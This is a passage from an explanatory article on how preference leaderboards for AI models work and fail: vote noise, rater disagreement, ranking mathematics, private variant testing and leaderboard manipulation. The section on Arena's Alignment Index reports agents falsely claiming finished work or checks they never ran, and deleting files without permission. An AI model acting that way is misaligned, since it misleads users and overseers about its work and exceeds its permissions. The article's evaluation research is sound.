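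Jung and colleagues found that the order of the models changes with the topic. A model that does well with programmers can lead the overall ranking without being the best at explaining tax rules. They built a tool that lets people choose the types of prompt they care about and see how the ranking changes. A library could use it to give more weight to questions about government forms, but doing so wouldn't make the voters more like the library's patrons.

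Some votes say very little about quality. More than 1,000 prompts in the data were bare greetings such as "hi there", yet people picked a winner in 79 percent of these comparisons, a higher share than in the data as a whole. Jung and colleagues suspect that many of the choices were arbitrary. If so, they pull models together without favouring any of them. When a fifth of voters choose at random, a true win rate of 64 percent becomes

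$$0.8 \times 0.64 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.612,$$

and a 100-point gap shrinks to about 79 points. If people instead chose the friendlier greeting, the votes would measure something real, but it would have little to do with how well the models answer difficult questions.

Many votes also follow short exchanges. Arena says comparisons that start partway through a conversation tend to have longer and harder prompts than its usual comparisons. A vote on an early answer can't show whether a model would lose track of a long task or whether its appeal would fade, as it partly did over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

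Landgrebe and Smith go further and conclude that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users on typical questions. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because it comes mainly from research on private testing and on how often different companies' models appear. Both could make a ranking unfair even if every voter chose the more accurate answer. Checking the facts in answers that people have voted on would test their conclusion better.

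### Checking the claims voters don't check

Jung and colleagues argue more narrowly, drawing on earlier research, that preference votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety. The month after they presented their paper, Arena published data that support the claim about factual correctness.

For a sample of comparisons, Arena's software extracted each factual claim checkable on the web. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The agents checked more than 2 million claims and judged 87 percent of those in ordinary text answers to be true. With about five claims per answer, that is roughly two false claims for every three answers. Answers to legal and government questions were the least accurate.

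Across models, the factuality score had only a weak positive correlation with the score from votes, and Arena described the two signals as "largely orthogonal". Someone who chose a model by its votes would therefore learn little about how often its claims are true.

Arena now offers a ranking that combines the two. In each comparison, the answer with the higher average probability of truth wins on factuality, and a larger margin counts as a stronger win. Arena then fits one set of strengths by minimising

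$$L = (1-w)\,L_{\text{votes}} + w\,L_{\text{facts}},$$

plus a small term that keeps the scores stable. Each $L$ measures how badly the strengths predict one kind of result. The default weight $w$ is 25 percent. An answer that makes no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model could do well on factuality by saying almost nothing. The votes are there to prevent this, since people rarely prefer an empty answer.

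As $w$ increased, most of the top models by votes lost points. Some decline is inevitable, because models at the top of one ranking will usually be less exceptional on a second measure that is only weakly related to the first. The decline therefore doesn't prove that companies sacrifice accuracy for popularity. The differences between companies are more informative. OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models gained or held steady with more weight on factuality, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models held steady or fell.

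The factuality score also has weaknesses. It averages over claims, so a wrong deduction limit counts no more than a wrong date in a historical aside. An answer with nine true claims and one false one scores lower than an answer with a single true claim, even if the first is more useful. The AI agents that check the claims can also be wrong. Still, the score is an outcome measure because it doesn't depend on what impressed the voter. Arena has kept it optional. According to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), visitors have to select it from a menu of corrections, so those who don't still see a ranking based on votes.

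### Rankings for agents

Voting on two answers works less well for agents, which may spend an hour searching the web, editing files and running programs. In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for agents that doesn't use pairwise votes. A user brings a real task, Arena randomly assigns one model to run the agent, and software records signals from the session, such as whether the task succeeded. A model's score on each signal is its average result minus the average across all models. For example, if 70 percent of a model's tasks succeed and the average is 64 percent, its score is +6 points.

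Random assignment is better than comparing ratings from people who picked their own model. It prevents a model from looking worse than it is because experts prefer it and bring it harder tasks. The tasks are also much longer than a typical chat, averaging about 16 tool calls per session in one week.

The first version of the leaderboard averaged five signals:

| Signal | What Arena recorded | Depends on the user's judgement? |
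|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click to approve or disapprove of a task | Yes |
| Praise or complaint | Whether praise outnumbered complaints in the user's messages | Yes |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted a fix after correcting the agent | Yes |
| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after one failed | No |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist | No |

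Despite its name, "confirmed success" measures the user's experience rather than the outcome, because it records only that the user clicked "approve". A user who approves a faulty tax form still adds to the agent's success rate. Tool hallucination and bash recovery (bash is a program for running typed commands) measure how smoothly an agent works. Tool hallucination doesn't depend on the user, but it doesn't measure false statements about the world either. An agent could do well on all five measures and still deliver a spreadsheet with the wrong total.

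Arena has since corrected two of these signals. Steerability originally counted only what happened after a user corrected the agent. An agent that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90 percent, while one that made one mistake and didn't fix it would score zero. Since September 2026, the measure has covered every turn that Arena can judge, so agents also get credit for getting things right the first time. In October, Arena replaced bash recovery with the number of failures per command, because the old measure gave no credit to agents whose commands never failed. It also replaced the simple rules for spotting failures with an LLM judge, after finding that the rules had flagged some successful tests as failures and missed some real errors.

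By late 2026, Arena ranked 69 models as coding agents using task completion, praise and complaints, steerability and bash reliability, but not tool hallucination.

### The Alignment Index

Users can only disapprove of failures they notice. When Arena examined agent sessions, it found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented the result as complete, which it called "bluffing". A user who believes the agent may click "approve" and thank it, and the session would then count as a success on two of the original signals.

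In October 2026, Arena (2026) introduced the Alignment Index, which covers failures of this kind. It compares 27 models on unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have finished, using 90,000 real agent sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they hadn't made.

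Arena's business is built on votes, so it has little reason to exaggerate what they miss. Its decision to add these measures is therefore good evidence that votes miss something important, though its customers may also want more kinds of test now that agents do more of their work. Arena still uses votes. They show which answers people find clear, relevant and pleasant to read, which fact-checking can't measure.

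Adding outcome measures also requires deciding how much each one counts. A library choosing an assistant for tax forms might want factuality to count for much more than Arena's default of 25 percent, while someone wanting help with a wedding toast might reasonably set it close to zero.

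## How raters differ and whose experience an average represents

If half the library's patrons choose assistant A and half choose B, every patron may be close to indifferent, or there may be two groups with firm and opposite tastes. The library can keep the cheaper assistant if its patrons are indifferent, but if they are divided, either choice will disappoint half of them.

To find out which is true, the library can ask the same patrons to choose again after another session. Suppose patron $i$ picks B with probability $p_i$ each time, without being influenced by the earlier choice. Then

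$$\text{Var}(p_i) = P(\text{B both times}) - P(\text{B})^2.$$

When half of all choices are for B and 25 percent of patrons pick B twice, the variance is zero, so patrons have no stable differences in taste. If 45 percent pick B twice instead, the variance is 0.20, close to its maximum of 0.25, and most patrons have a firm favourite. A single round of voting would give the same result in both cases.

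### The PRISM dataset

Many early preference datasets recorded little about the people who gave the preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries about their backgrounds and values. Together, the participants then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, some about anything they liked and others about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered the opening message of each conversation. Participants rated each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

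The models' rankings depended on where participants came from. Compared with their overall rankings, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among people in the United States, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Rankings also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversies but not in open-ended ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

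Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy. But people also disagreed when they asked almost the same question, such as whether God exists, so differences in what people ask can't explain all the disagreement.

Kirk and colleagues then tested how well a single model could serve everyone. In the US sample, the most popular model received the top rating 45 percent of the time when it appeared with three others. That is well above the 25 percent expected by chance, but people still preferred another model's answer more than half the time. Models chosen by panels of 100 white participants tended to suit the US sample as a whole at least as well as models chosen by representative panels, but they suited non-white participants less well.

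### Ratings that change when nothing else does

Some disagreement in PRISM comes from individual raters' inconsistency rather than differences in taste. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated similar exchanges more than once. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on people's ratings.) One person had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100. In 136 of 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges, the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

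In 44 of those 136 cases, the two exchanges were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of these to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and another 14 to opinions formed on the spot. For example, someone rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Since the researchers picked the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the breakdown doesn't show how common each cause is among ratings in general.

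Inconsistent raters can also shift an average. In a second dataset, people scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be an artefact, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Age, politics and other personal characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency, so evaluators can't avoid inconsistent raters by recruiting different kinds of people.

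Repeating a question won't reveal that people understand it differently. One library patron may take "helpful" to mean informative and another reassuring, and both may answer consistently for years. The library should then rewrite the question, because the patrons may agree about how informative and how reassuring the system was even if their ratings differ.

### Age, purpose and culture

HUMAINE, a leaderboard run by the research recruitment company Prolific, compares the preferences of different groups on a much larger scale. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe it in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, divided into 22 groups by age, ethnicity and politics within each country. Participants chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once. They then picked the better model overall and on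 four qualities, or declared a tie.

The table shows how far a model's rank within a group typically was from its overall rank among the 28 models:

| Groups defined by | Average difference in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and among older people in both countries.

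Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so even randomly chosen groups would have ranked them somewhat differently. But each of the 22 groups contributed a similar number of comparisons, so chance alone probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as politics or ethnicity. It is less clear whether older people have different tastes, because participants chose their own topics and older people may have asked about different things.

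Rankings can depend heavily on what people use the models for, so two people with the same tastes could need different models. When Jung and colleagues ranked Arena's models separately for 53 types of prompt, the correlation with the overall ranking was above 0.93 for questions about home maintenance but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing.

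Votes can also hide cultural differences when the answers to choose from are too similar. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose among a standard AI answer and three others that the researchers selected to express different values. Someone struggling with a loss, for example, might prefer comfort that draws on their faith or comfort that doesn't mention religion.

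People within every country surveyed differed widely in their preferences. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. Someone who wants a religious answer can't vote for one if both models give secular answers, so agreement in a vote can come from a lack of choice. The survey probably overstates how much people disagree about ordinary AI answers, since the researchers chose the options to bring out differences in values.

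Zhang and colleagues then built a dataset called Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. To get more varied options, they asked a model to write several answers at once that represented diverse values. In tests, this raised the share of answer sets with at least one traditional answer from 15 to 60 percent. Only one person rated each conversation in PRISM, but at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so researchers can separate differences in taste from differences in what people asked.

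### Experts and ordinary raters

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tests whether hiring experts changes the result. The main dataset, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair. Jha focused on 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, as did the two experts. Even on these presumably easier pairs, the two groups reached different verdicts 23.6 percent of the time and picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Across the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed with each other on half the pairs.

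Yet experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in exactly the same order, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Jha calculated how far this would hold for other leaderboards. If two models' win rates are $g$ percentage points apart, the chance that switching from one group of raters to the other reverses their order is about

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{g}{2.6}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and 2.6 is the standard deviation of the change in the gap. The chance is 38 percent for models 0.8 points apart and 5 percent for models 4.3 points apart. With ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one changes place, and with twenty it is almost certain. These figures extrapolate from only six models. They also count a single swap between neighbours, which may not matter much to someone choosing a model.

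Whether to trust experts depends on what the rating is for. Experts are more likely to notice errors. Jung and colleagues found that when two AI models judged only one of the two answers to a maths question on Arena to be correct, voters chose that answer 74 percent of the time. But an accountant can't tell a library whether its patrons found an explanation clear. Even for judgements that need expertise, evaluators shouldn't assume that one expert's view represents the others'. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement between experts as something to study, not only as error to remove.

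The choice of raters also affects how accurate an LLM judge appears. Jha tested three LLM judges, and all agreed with crowdworkers more often than with experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Any report that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore specify who the raters were.

### People who use the same scale differently

Two patrons can have equally good sessions but give them different marks. A simple model splits patron $i$'s rating of assistant $j$ into five parts:

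$$R_{ij} = m + q_j + l_i + t_{ij} + \epsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $m$ is the overall average, $q_j$ is how far above or below $m$ people rate assistant $j$ on average, $l_i$ is patron $i$'s leniency, $t_{ij}$ is that patron's particular taste for assistant $j$, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is noise. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) divides the variation in ratings in a similar way. Evaluators can estimate a patron's leniency from their average rating over many assistants, but to separate taste from noise, they need the patron to rate the same assistant more than once.

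If each patron rates both assistants, the patron's leniency cancels out in the difference between the two ratings. If each patron rates only one, randomly assigning patrons to assistants makes the two groups about equally lenient on average.

*Rating the Raters* (2026) found that raters' strictness varied from question to question, so a single correction for each rater may not be enough. The paper used Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing that can estimate each rater's strictness along with the quality of what they rate.

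People also differ in how much of the scale they use:

| Patron | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Two of the three patrons prefer A, but B has the higher average because the third patron gave more extreme marks. That patron may have had a terrible experience with A, or may tend to use the ends of the scale. Converting each patron's marks to z-scores would give everyone equal influence, and A would have the higher average, but it would also erase the difference between a mild preference and a strong one. Asking patrons to choose between the assistants has the same effect.

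Asking people to choose between models doesn't remove every difference in how they answer. In HUMAINE, people aged 55 and over declared ties in 12.5 percent of overall comparisons, compared with 9.7 percent for people aged 18 to 34. Older participants may have seen less difference between the models or been more willing to say they saw none.

### What a single score does when voters disagree

Most leaderboards fit one strength score per model, as though all voters had the same underlying preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that when voters differ in ways the data don't record, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count (average win rate).

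The proof uses the fact that the Bradley–Terry model's predicted wins match the actual wins. If every pair meets equally often, the fitted strength $s_a$ of each option $a$ satisfies

$$\sum_b \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}} = \sum_b P(a \text{ beats } b).$$

The left side rises whenever $s_a$ rises relative to the other strengths, so a stronger option has a larger total on the right and therefore a higher average win rate.

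This can put a different option first from the one that wins every head-to-head vote. Suppose 55 percent of voters rank three models A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45 percent rank them B, C, A. Each number in the table is the share of voters who prefer the model in that row to the one in that column:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
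| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

Model A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the highest average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these votes puts B about 92 points ahead of A on Arena's scale and predicts that B would beat A 63 percent of the time, although B actually wins only 45 percent. If the leaderboard removes C, A comes first, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The order of two models can therefore depend on which other models are present, and developers may be able to exploit this.

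The ranking can also depend on how often each pair is compared. If A is compared with B more often than either is compared with C, the direct comparison between A and B counts for more. In this example, A ranks first if A-C and B-C comparisons are each less than about 22 percent as common as A-B comparisons. Arena doesn't show all its models equally often, so its ranking may not match a simple Borda count.

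Voters may also gain by misrepresenting their preferences. If the 55 percent who favour A falsely rank B last, B's average falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, while A stays at 0.55 and wins.

Putting B first may be right, since A is the last choice of 45 percent of voters and B is everyone's first or second choice. Which is better for voters overall depends on how strong their preferences are, which rankings don't record.

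Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US government aid for low-income students. Suppose that 80 percent of users each lose one unit of benefit from seeing the information, while the other 20 percent each gain ten. The average gain is 1.2 units, but users vote four to one against showing the information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited comparisons. A single score does rank the options correctly when voters differ only by random variation that affects every option in the same way.

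### Remedies and their costs

**Reporting by group** is the simplest remedy, and it would show that Magistral appeals more to younger people. But each group has fewer votes, so its ranking is noisier. HUMAINE reduces this problem by estimating one overall strength for each model and then adjusting it for the voter's age, ethnicity and politics. These adjustments are added together, so they could miss a preference found only among, say, young conservatives. People within any group also differ from one another.

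**Reweighting** makes the sample resemble the population that will use the system. Suppose 70 percent of younger patrons and 40 percent of older ones prefer assistant B. If 80 of the 100 patrons surveyed are young, B gets 64 percent of the votes. If only 40 percent of all patrons are young, the corrected figure is

$$0.4 \times 0.70 + 0.6 \times 0.40 = 0.52.$$

B's large lead has almost disappeared. The correction also makes the estimate less certain, because the 20 older patrons now count for 60 percent of the result. The survey is then about as precise as an equally weighted survey of 50 people. Reweighting can't correct for characteristics that nobody recorded, and it still produces one average for everybody.

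**Modelling a distribution** means giving each answer a range of scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method estimates a mean and a spread for each answer, so it can distinguish an answer everyone finds acceptable from one that people love or hate. When they trained it on a mixture of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, the content of the answers explained 53 percent of the variation in its estimated scores, compared with 89 percent for helpfulness alone and 77 percent for harmlessness alone. The drop correctly reflected the mixture's two standards. But a wide spread can come from noise as well as taste, and it doesn't show who disagrees. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) instead uses a model in which raters can differ both in how sharply they distinguish between systems and in which ones they prefer.

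Personal rankings avoid averaging over people, but they need many votes from each person. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo ratings. The researchers conclude that overall rankings fail most users.

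The gap between these two correlations, which come from the same votes, is a reason to doubt that conclusion. Users averaged 59 prompts each, so a typical model appeared in only about six of a user's comparisons. If a user preferred a model 60 percent of the time, the standard error of its win rate over six votes would be 20 percentage points. Even users with identical tastes would get very different rankings. Simulating such users would show how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in taste.

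Gârbacea and colleagues found that a user's topics and writing style helped predict their ranking of AI systems, reducing the error by 35 percent for Elo and 12 percent for Bradley–Terry compared with giving everyone the average ranking. This suggests that some differences between users are real, though the predictions were tested on only 18 users. A drawback of more accurate personal rankings is that they would recommend flattering assistants to people who like flattery.

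**Social choice rules**, which come from voting theory, can combine preferences without assuming that one score fits everyone. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, studied a rule that picks a model at random for each user. It sets the probabilities so that no other model would beat the chosen one more than half the time on average. In the three-model example, the rule always picks A, the last choice of 45 percent of voters.

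Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a "robust" version that protects the worst-served group. If it treated the two blocs of voters in the example as groups, it would pick A and B half the time each. On Arena's data, with users grouped by language, the ordinary rule always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its picks among four models. In votes held out for testing, the robust version improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly worsened them for the best-served ones.

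But someone has to decide which groups to protect, and the result is an unranked set of good models. Random assignment is also an odd way to serve people whose preferences are known. If the library can afford both assistants, it can let patrons choose.

### When an average is informative

An average can represent everyone when raters nearly agree. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 AI responses, and the average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.967. Replacing one of the nine would barely have changed the result.

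When raters agree little more than chance would predict, even which system wins may depend on who took part. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, calls such a majority vote "a fragile artifact" of the sample and recommends reporting the whole distribution of preferences. If half the patrons give assistant A a 5 and half give it a 1, the average of 3 doesn't represent any patron's experience.

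People can disagree strongly about how good the assistants are and still agree about which is better. If most patrons in every age group choose B over A, B will win whatever the library's mix of ages. The library needs to know that mix only when the groups disagree about the winner.

An average can also be useful when it describes no individual, if the decision depends only on a total. If half the patrons will certainly use A again and the other half never will, the library can plan for 50 percent to return, but it would be wrong to tell any particular patron that they have an even chance of liking A.

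## How a leaderboard rank can rise without a better model

A ranking can be unfair even when voters are honest and careful, because companies decide which models to enter. A company can test many versions in private and publish the one with the best score, or submit one version to the leaderboard and release another to the public. Someone less scrupulous could also add votes, prompts or extra models to raise a favourite's rank.

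### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of one model to Arena under ten codenames. Different people vote on each copy, so the scores differ by chance. If the company publishes only the highest, that score will usually be too high.

After $m$ votes against opponents of about equal strength, the standard error of a score is roughly

$$\sigma \approx \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{2}{\sqrt{m}} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{m}}$$

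points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena requires before it lists a model. If all $n$ copies have the same true score $\mu$, the highest observed score is on average

$$E[\text{highest}] = \mu + c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. The last two columns show how many points too high the published score would be:

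| Identical copies tested | $c_n$ | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

On Arena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, an extra 22 points would have moved the eighth-placed model up to second.

New votes gradually correct the error. If the luckiest of ten copies of a model is rated 17 points too high after 1,000 votes, another 9,000 votes reduce the excess to about 1.7 points.

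Companies normally test variants whose true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the best observed score exceeds the average variant's by about $c_n\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$, and a share $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of that lead is real. With ten variants, $\sigma = 11$ and $\tau = 20$, the winner leads by about 35 points, of which 27 are real and 8 are luck. The company has then found a version that Arena's voters do prefer, though perhaps only for its tone or formatting.

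### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted the private variants on Arena's main leaderboard between January and March 2025. They found 27 from Meta and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images. The paper discloses that several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

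*The Leaderboard Illusion* tested how much luck matters by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B to LMArena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits this noise when it publishes only the higher of two scores. With confidence intervals of about 21 points either way, picking the higher score from two identical copies adds about 6 points on average.

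The two sides disagreed more about how large the gain could be. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives two different results: about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. LMArena simulated 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each and found a gain of about 11 points. That is close to the table's figure of 14, which ignores ties and so slightly overstates the noise.

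LMArena's technical comment, *Feedback on Figure 7*, attributes the larger figures to the researchers' assumption about how much variants differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points. That is far more than noise would produce after 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters like the variants.

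LMArena argues that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. Buyers benefit if the company releases the version that voters preferred. But a company with only one entry has to guess which of its versions voters will like, so the ranking partly reflects how much testing each company did.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many variants as LMArena had capacity for. It promised to state this explicitly in a future policy, which suggests that some smaller developers may not have known.

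### More appearances and more data

Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2 percent of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) together received 29.7 percent. A single Google or OpenAI model appeared in up to 34 percent of a day's comparisons, compared with at most 3.3 percent for any model from the startup Reka.

LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, and that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of the total. The figures from Singh and colleagues give nearly the same share, 38.6 percent, once their separate category for fully open-source models (8.9 percent) is included.

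Extra appearances make a model's score more precise without systematically raising it. They help the company mainly by showing it more of what visitors ask, and some prompts recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from Arena in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much this data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. An LLM judge compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. The researchers also tested the versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

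| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues take the contrast as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model adapted to Arena's prompts without improving in general. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so the experiment doesn't measure gains on Arena itself. ArenaHard's results correlate at 98.6 percent with Arena's, but the correlation could weaken for models trained on Arena data if the training raises the automated judge's ratings more than people's. The flat MMLU scores aren't decisive either, because a model could become better at answering people's questions without learning more facts.

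### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version tuned for chat, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", quickly took second place on LMArena. Meta highlighted the score in its press release, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025), but it had released a different version to the public.

*Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that LMArena then added the public version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. According to the article, scores often differ only marginally between models, so a drop of 30 places can make the gap in votes look larger than it was.

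LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In an accompanying statement, reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers".

Meta replied that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the model's name included "Experimental". But Meta had not told readers that the public version might score differently. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice-president for generative AI, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on the benchmarks.

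The votes may have measured the experimental version's popularity accurately. The mistake was to present its score as evidence about another model.

### What Arena changed

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires a company that wants a score for a model before its full public release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although Arena's code listed only 47 as retired.

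Other changes deal with noise and repetition. In July 2025, Arena started giving less weight to the comparisons it shows most often and capped the number of votes that count for the most common prompts. The cap removed about 10 percent of all votes. Since September 2025, if a model was first tested anonymously, Arena has marked its score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after its release.

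Companies can still test several variants in private and see the results. Only the variant a company releases gets a public score, as Arena's *FAQ* explains. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and set a public limit on private tests, such as three variants at a time. The "preliminary" label warns readers that a score may be inflated, but the policy doesn't require Arena to discard the votes the company used to choose its variant.

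### Deliberate manipulation

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied how far someone could raise a model's rank on purpose. They used a public set of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models and simulated several kinds of manipulation:

| Manipulation | How it works | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | People vote for whatever helps the favoured model, even in comparisons between other models | 20 places |
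| Strategic prompting | People ask questions that suit the favoured model, then vote honestly | 15 places |
| Strategic nomination | Someone enters extra models that the favoured model beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Nomination and prompting combined | | 45 places |

Fleisig and colleagues simulated these rises on past data. They did not alter the live rankings and do not report any actual fraud. Large rises were also rare, and even with nomination and prompting combined, only nine models rose more than ten places.

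All these methods exploit the fact that a Bradley–Terry ranking roughly follows each model's average win rate, so a model's position depends on more than its own comparisons. Suppose models A and B each win half their votes against the other, and each beats a third model, D, 60 percent of the time. Both have an average win rate of 55 percent. Someone now enters ten copies of a model that A beats 80 percent of the time and B beats 55 percent of the time. If every pair meets equally often, the averages become

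$$\text{A: } \frac{0.5+0.6+10\times0.8}{12} = 0.76, \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.5+0.6+10\times0.55}{12} = 0.55.$$

A is now well ahead, though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Strategic prompting has a similar effect, but it adds questions that favour a model instead of opponents that do. For example, adding votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model from 33rd place to 18th.

The simplest defence against nomination is to stop anyone from entering many similar models at once. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a version of the formula that gives less weight to wins by low-ranked models. With this weighting, the largest rise from nomination fell from 15 places to 8, but the average possible rise increased slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. The weighting also changes the ranking even when nobody is cheating.

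Some evidence from real elections suggests that such weighting helps. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count, and political scientists have documented effective strategic voting and nomination there. Nauru uses a version that gives one point to a voter's first choice, half a point to the second, a third of a point to the third, and so on. The same tactics seem much less effective in Nauru.

To counter strategic prompting, a leaderboard could group similar prompts and give each group a fixed weight, so that many questions in one language wouldn't change the overall result. This is hard to do well because a manipulator can choose a less obvious kind of question. Verifying accounts and checking for people whose votes consistently help one model would make strategic voting harder. Fleisig and colleagues also recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons and voting on only a few.

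Leaderboards with more votes are also somewhat harder to manipulate. In the simulations, a rise of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2 percent of the total. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to the total, so the same rise on Arena's main text leaderboard, which has 9.2 million votes, might take up to about 185,000. Smaller leaderboards for specialised tasks are easier to manipulate.

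### How few votes can decide first place

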